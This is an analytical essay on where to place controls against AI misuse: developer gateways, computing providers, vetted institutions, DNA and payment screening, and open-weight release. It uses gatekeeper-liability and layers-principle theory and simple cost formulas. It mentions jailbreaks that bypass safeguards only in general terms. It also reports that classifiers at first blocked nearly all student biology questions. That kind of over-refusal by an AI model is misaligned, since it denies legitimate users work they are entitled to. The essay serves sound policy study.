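OpenAI acts as a bouncer when it rejects an unverified business. The hospital is more like a chaperone for its engineer, because it knows the engineer's job and can compare requests with assigned work. Nobody has a similar relationship with the criminal. OpenAI could watch the rented account for suspicious patterns, but the criminal can abandon the account as soon as it attracts attention. A cloud host acts as a whistleblower when it reports a suspicious customer to the authorities.

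#### When liability backfires

A badly designed liability rule can discourage the screening it should encourage. Zittrain describes two American lawsuits about defamation on early online services. In 1991 CompuServe escaped liability for a newsletter in its library because the court wrongly believed the company couldn't screen what people uploaded. In 1995 a court treated Prodigy as a publisher, with more responsibility for its users' messages, because the company advertised a family-friendly service and removed objectionable posts. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year.

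A law that held AI developers liable only for misuse they knew about could have the same effect. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, so it might face more liability than a competitor that deletes its traffic immediately.

Liability can also lead companies to block too much, as Chinese platforms do. Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* expects internet providers to overblock too if the law makes them fully liable, because their incentives differ from their users'.

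Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that Kraakman's approach treats the people a gatekeeper can refuse mainly as possible wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights. On her view, a company that controls what people can read and discuss has duties to them as well as to possible victims. An AI developer might meet such a duty by telling users why it refused a request and giving them a way to appeal.

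#### Paying to find out

On the legal blog The Laboratorium (2023), James Grimmelmann and a co-author, Zhang, described an economic model in which a platform has options besides allowing or blocking. It knows only the probability that something is harmful, but it can pay to find out for certain.

The earlier decision rule for refusals extends easily to this case. Let p again be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm a refusal would prevent, and B the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Let k be the cost of an investigation that always gives the right answer. On average, allowing the request costs pH and refusing it costs (1 − p)B. Investigation is the best choice when

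k < pH and k < (1 − p)B

Suppose a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100,000 in harm, and wrongly refusing it costs $50. Allowing the request then costs $100 on average and refusing it costs about $50, so an investigation is worthwhile if it costs less than about $50. For that amount, a person could hardly check whether a hospital has the authority to test its software. But if a $1,000 check covers the hospital's next 10,000 requests, it costs 10 cents per request.

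This helps explain why developers verify organisations in advance instead of investigating each suspicious prompt. Checking an organisation once takes less work, but it is less accurate than it is in the model, because an approved organisation may employ a dishonest engineer or lose a password.

### Acting at the layer of the problem

Solum and Chung (2004), in *The Layers Principle*, asked which part of the internet a law should regulate. They divided the internet into six layers. Content is at the top, followed by applications, three layers of software that carry data, and the physical cables at the bottom. They argued that a law should act at the layer where the problem lies, or as close to it as possible. If the layers are numbered from 1 (content) to 6 (cables), the distance between the layer with the problem, x, and the layer the law regulates, y, is

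D = |x − y|

Solum and Chung give the example of a country that cuts its cables to the outside world to keep out pornography. The cables are five layers away from the content, the largest distance possible. The law also blocks baseball scores and scholarly papers, while people can still reach pornography by satellite or an international phone call. Solum and Chung think laws that cross layers will always block innocent uses and miss part of their target.

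A second part of their principle forbids laws that make one layer treat data differently based on information available only at another layer. For example, a law requiring cables to carry everything except file-sharing traffic would violate this part.

AI services have different layers from the internet, so the principle applies to them only by analogy. The criminal's request for an exploit is a content problem, and a classifier that refuses such requests acts at the content layer. Shutting down the chips that run the model would stop the criminal but also cut off the hospital. A law requiring companies that rent out machines to judge their customers' prompts would resemble the forbidden rule for cables, because those companies would have to inspect data they otherwise only process.

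The principle is less of an objection to proposals that hosts report very large training runs, because the concern there is the amount of computing, which a host can measure from its own records.

The June order on Fable 5 does badly by this standard. Officials worried about what people might get the model to do, but they restricted access by nationality. The order cut off Americans who had done nothing wrong, and it didn't stop anyone from finding the same flaws with other models.

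#### Exceptions to the principle

Solum and Chung propose a strong presumption against crossing layers, which officials can overcome if they have a compelling reason and no alternative that respects the layers. They count a serious threat to national defence as compelling, so the government could argue that the order qualified. Anthropic's new classifier, a narrower control, didn't exist on 12 June. If the danger was as serious as officials believed, the exception might have applied, but only for as long as Anthropic needed to build the classifier.

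Solum and Chung preferred a presumption to weighing each case separately, partly because many small exceptions, each of which may do little damage, could together make it much harder to build new services. Officials also can't estimate the value of inventions that a rule prevents. For example, nobody could have estimated the value of the World Wide Web before Tim Berners-Lee thought of it.

The same uncertainty is a reason not to write today's layers into law. AI companies reorganise their services quickly. For instance, the job of reviewing Fable traffic on Bedrock moved from Anthropic to Amazon within a few months. A law that assigned the review to a particular layer might have prevented the change.

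### Finding a willing end

Barnes and colleagues conclude that filtering should happen at the ends of a connection whenever possible, because someone at a cooperative end usually understands the context well enough to block precisely. They caution that there are no good technical solutions, only a "least bad" one.

The hospital wants to prevent misuse of its account, and its engineer accepts the hospital's rules as part of the job. Because both are willing to cooperate, the hospital's gateway can apply detailed limits, such as allowing exploit tests only on a copy of the records system.

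The criminal won't cooperate, so OpenAI is the only cooperative party at either end of that route. If the criminal runs an open-weight model on a home computer, the criminal controls both ends, so the advice doesn't help. If the criminal rents a machine, the hosting company might cooperate, but it is in the middle of the route and may know only who pays the bill.

Barnes and colleagues also suggest a bargain in which the network gives users broader unfiltered access if they accept some filtering at their own end. OpenAI's Daybreak offers a similar bargain. A hospital that accepts identity checks, limits on sharing and responsibility for its staff gets fewer refusals from the model. The bargain works only with users who have something to offer, which excludes many independent researchers.

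The three theories suggest similar treatment for the hospital, because it knows its staff, is close to the problem and wants to cooperate. They differ more over the criminal. Barnes and colleagues' advice and the layers principle both favour a refusal at OpenAI's gateway. Under Kraakman's test, the case for refusing also depends on whether it would prevent the attack, which depends on what else the criminal can use.

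### The case for each placement

#### The developer's gateway

A developer can read each request, change its safeguards within days and withdraw a dangerous model. No other enforcer can do all of this without the developer's help. Although *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* is sceptical of access controls, it agrees that central deployment lets developers track how people use a model and cut off access when necessary.

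The safeguards are also improving. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attacks designed to bypass them succeed less often than before, though still at a relatively high rate. A supporter of the gateway can accept that safeguards are imperfect, because a developer can run several on the same server. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that when one layer of safeguards fails, another may prevent harm.

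#### Computing providers

People who avoid every AI developer still need computers, and few companies can supply thousands of advanced chips. Those companies resemble Mann's payment companies because a customer they refuse can't easily find a substitute.

A host can also identify its biggest customers and cut them off without reading anyone's prompts. Supporters such as Egan and Heim are mainly concerned with someone who wants to build a dangerous model and may not want to restrict it. Controls at other companies' gateways would not affect such a project.

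#### Vetted institutions

Employers and universities know who their people are and can discipline them. A developer that gives its most capable model to 100 known organisations has a short list to supervise, and investigators know where to start if something goes wrong.

Supporters of this approach can also argue that it helps defenders more than a heavily filtered public model, which refuses to provide the exploits a security team needs to test its patches. This argument doesn't depend on classifiers being able to recognise a person's purpose.

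#### Physical steps

A model can describe how to make a virus, but making one may still involve ordering DNA, buying specialised equipment and working in a laboratory for weeks. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is.

These checks apply whether the customer learned from a closed model, an open-weight one or a textbook. They leave students free to ask biology questions, which Anthropic's classifiers at first blocked almost completely. A DNA sequence also reveals more about a project than a question about antibodies does.

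Attacking a hospital's computers doesn't require a laboratory, but a criminal who wants a ransom has to collect it. Barnes and colleagues recommend working with the finance industry to identify and limit illegal transactions, and Mann's argument about payment companies supports the same approach. This wouldn't stop someone who attacks the hospital for political reasons.

#### Open access and stronger defences

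*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* argues that access controls "fall apart" once a model is widely available. It recommends that defenders prepare by building AI agents that can attack, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting access may undermine safety. For a hospital in a country that a developer doesn't support, an open-weight model may be the best tool it can get to protect its patients. Outside researchers can also examine a published model without the developer's permission.

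The paper supports taking precautions when publishing models, including safety tests before release and releases in stages. It also supports watermarks, which are hidden signals that connect generated material to the model that produced it. A watermark can't prevent misuse, but it makes anonymous misuse harder. The paper acknowledges that skilled attackers can often remove such protections, and treats them as parts of a larger system.

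Supporters of open access often also worry that a few companies and governments will control the most powerful models. Publishing the weights only partly solves this, because someone with one rented server can't match a company with 100,000 chips, even if both have the same model.

### The facts behind the disagreement

People who favour different placements often expect different things about the same few facts.

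| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Will open-weight models stay well behind on the dangerous task? | A refusal at the developer's gateway prevents or delays harm | Blocked users soon have a substitute |
| Does the misuse need a lot of computing? | Large cloud hosts can notice it | Checks on large customers miss it |
| Do most legitimate users belong to an organisation that can vouch for them? | Vetting institutions shuts out few defenders | An allowlist excludes many of them |
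| Does the attack need a visible purchase or payment? | Suppliers or banks can stop it | Access to the model matters more |
| Can defenders fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them? | Wide access may do more good than harm | Wide access gives attackers an opening |

The answers vary with the kind of harm, so someone can consistently favour DNA screening for biology and controls at the gateway for cybersecurity.

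Evidence on how well the controls work is also limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that little is known about how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. A developer may know what share of test jailbreaks its classifier blocks without knowing how many criminals were blocked and then succeeded with another model.

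For the question about defenders, a simple calculation shows what researchers would need to measure. Suppose a developer gives defenders a new capability g months before attackers get something equivalent, and an organisation needs r months to find and repair its weaknesses. It is then exposed for

r − g months

or not at all if r is smaller than g. With a head start of six months, a software company that needs two months to repair its product has time to spare. A hospital that needs a year to replace an old records system is exposed for six months, and publishing the model on the first day would double that.
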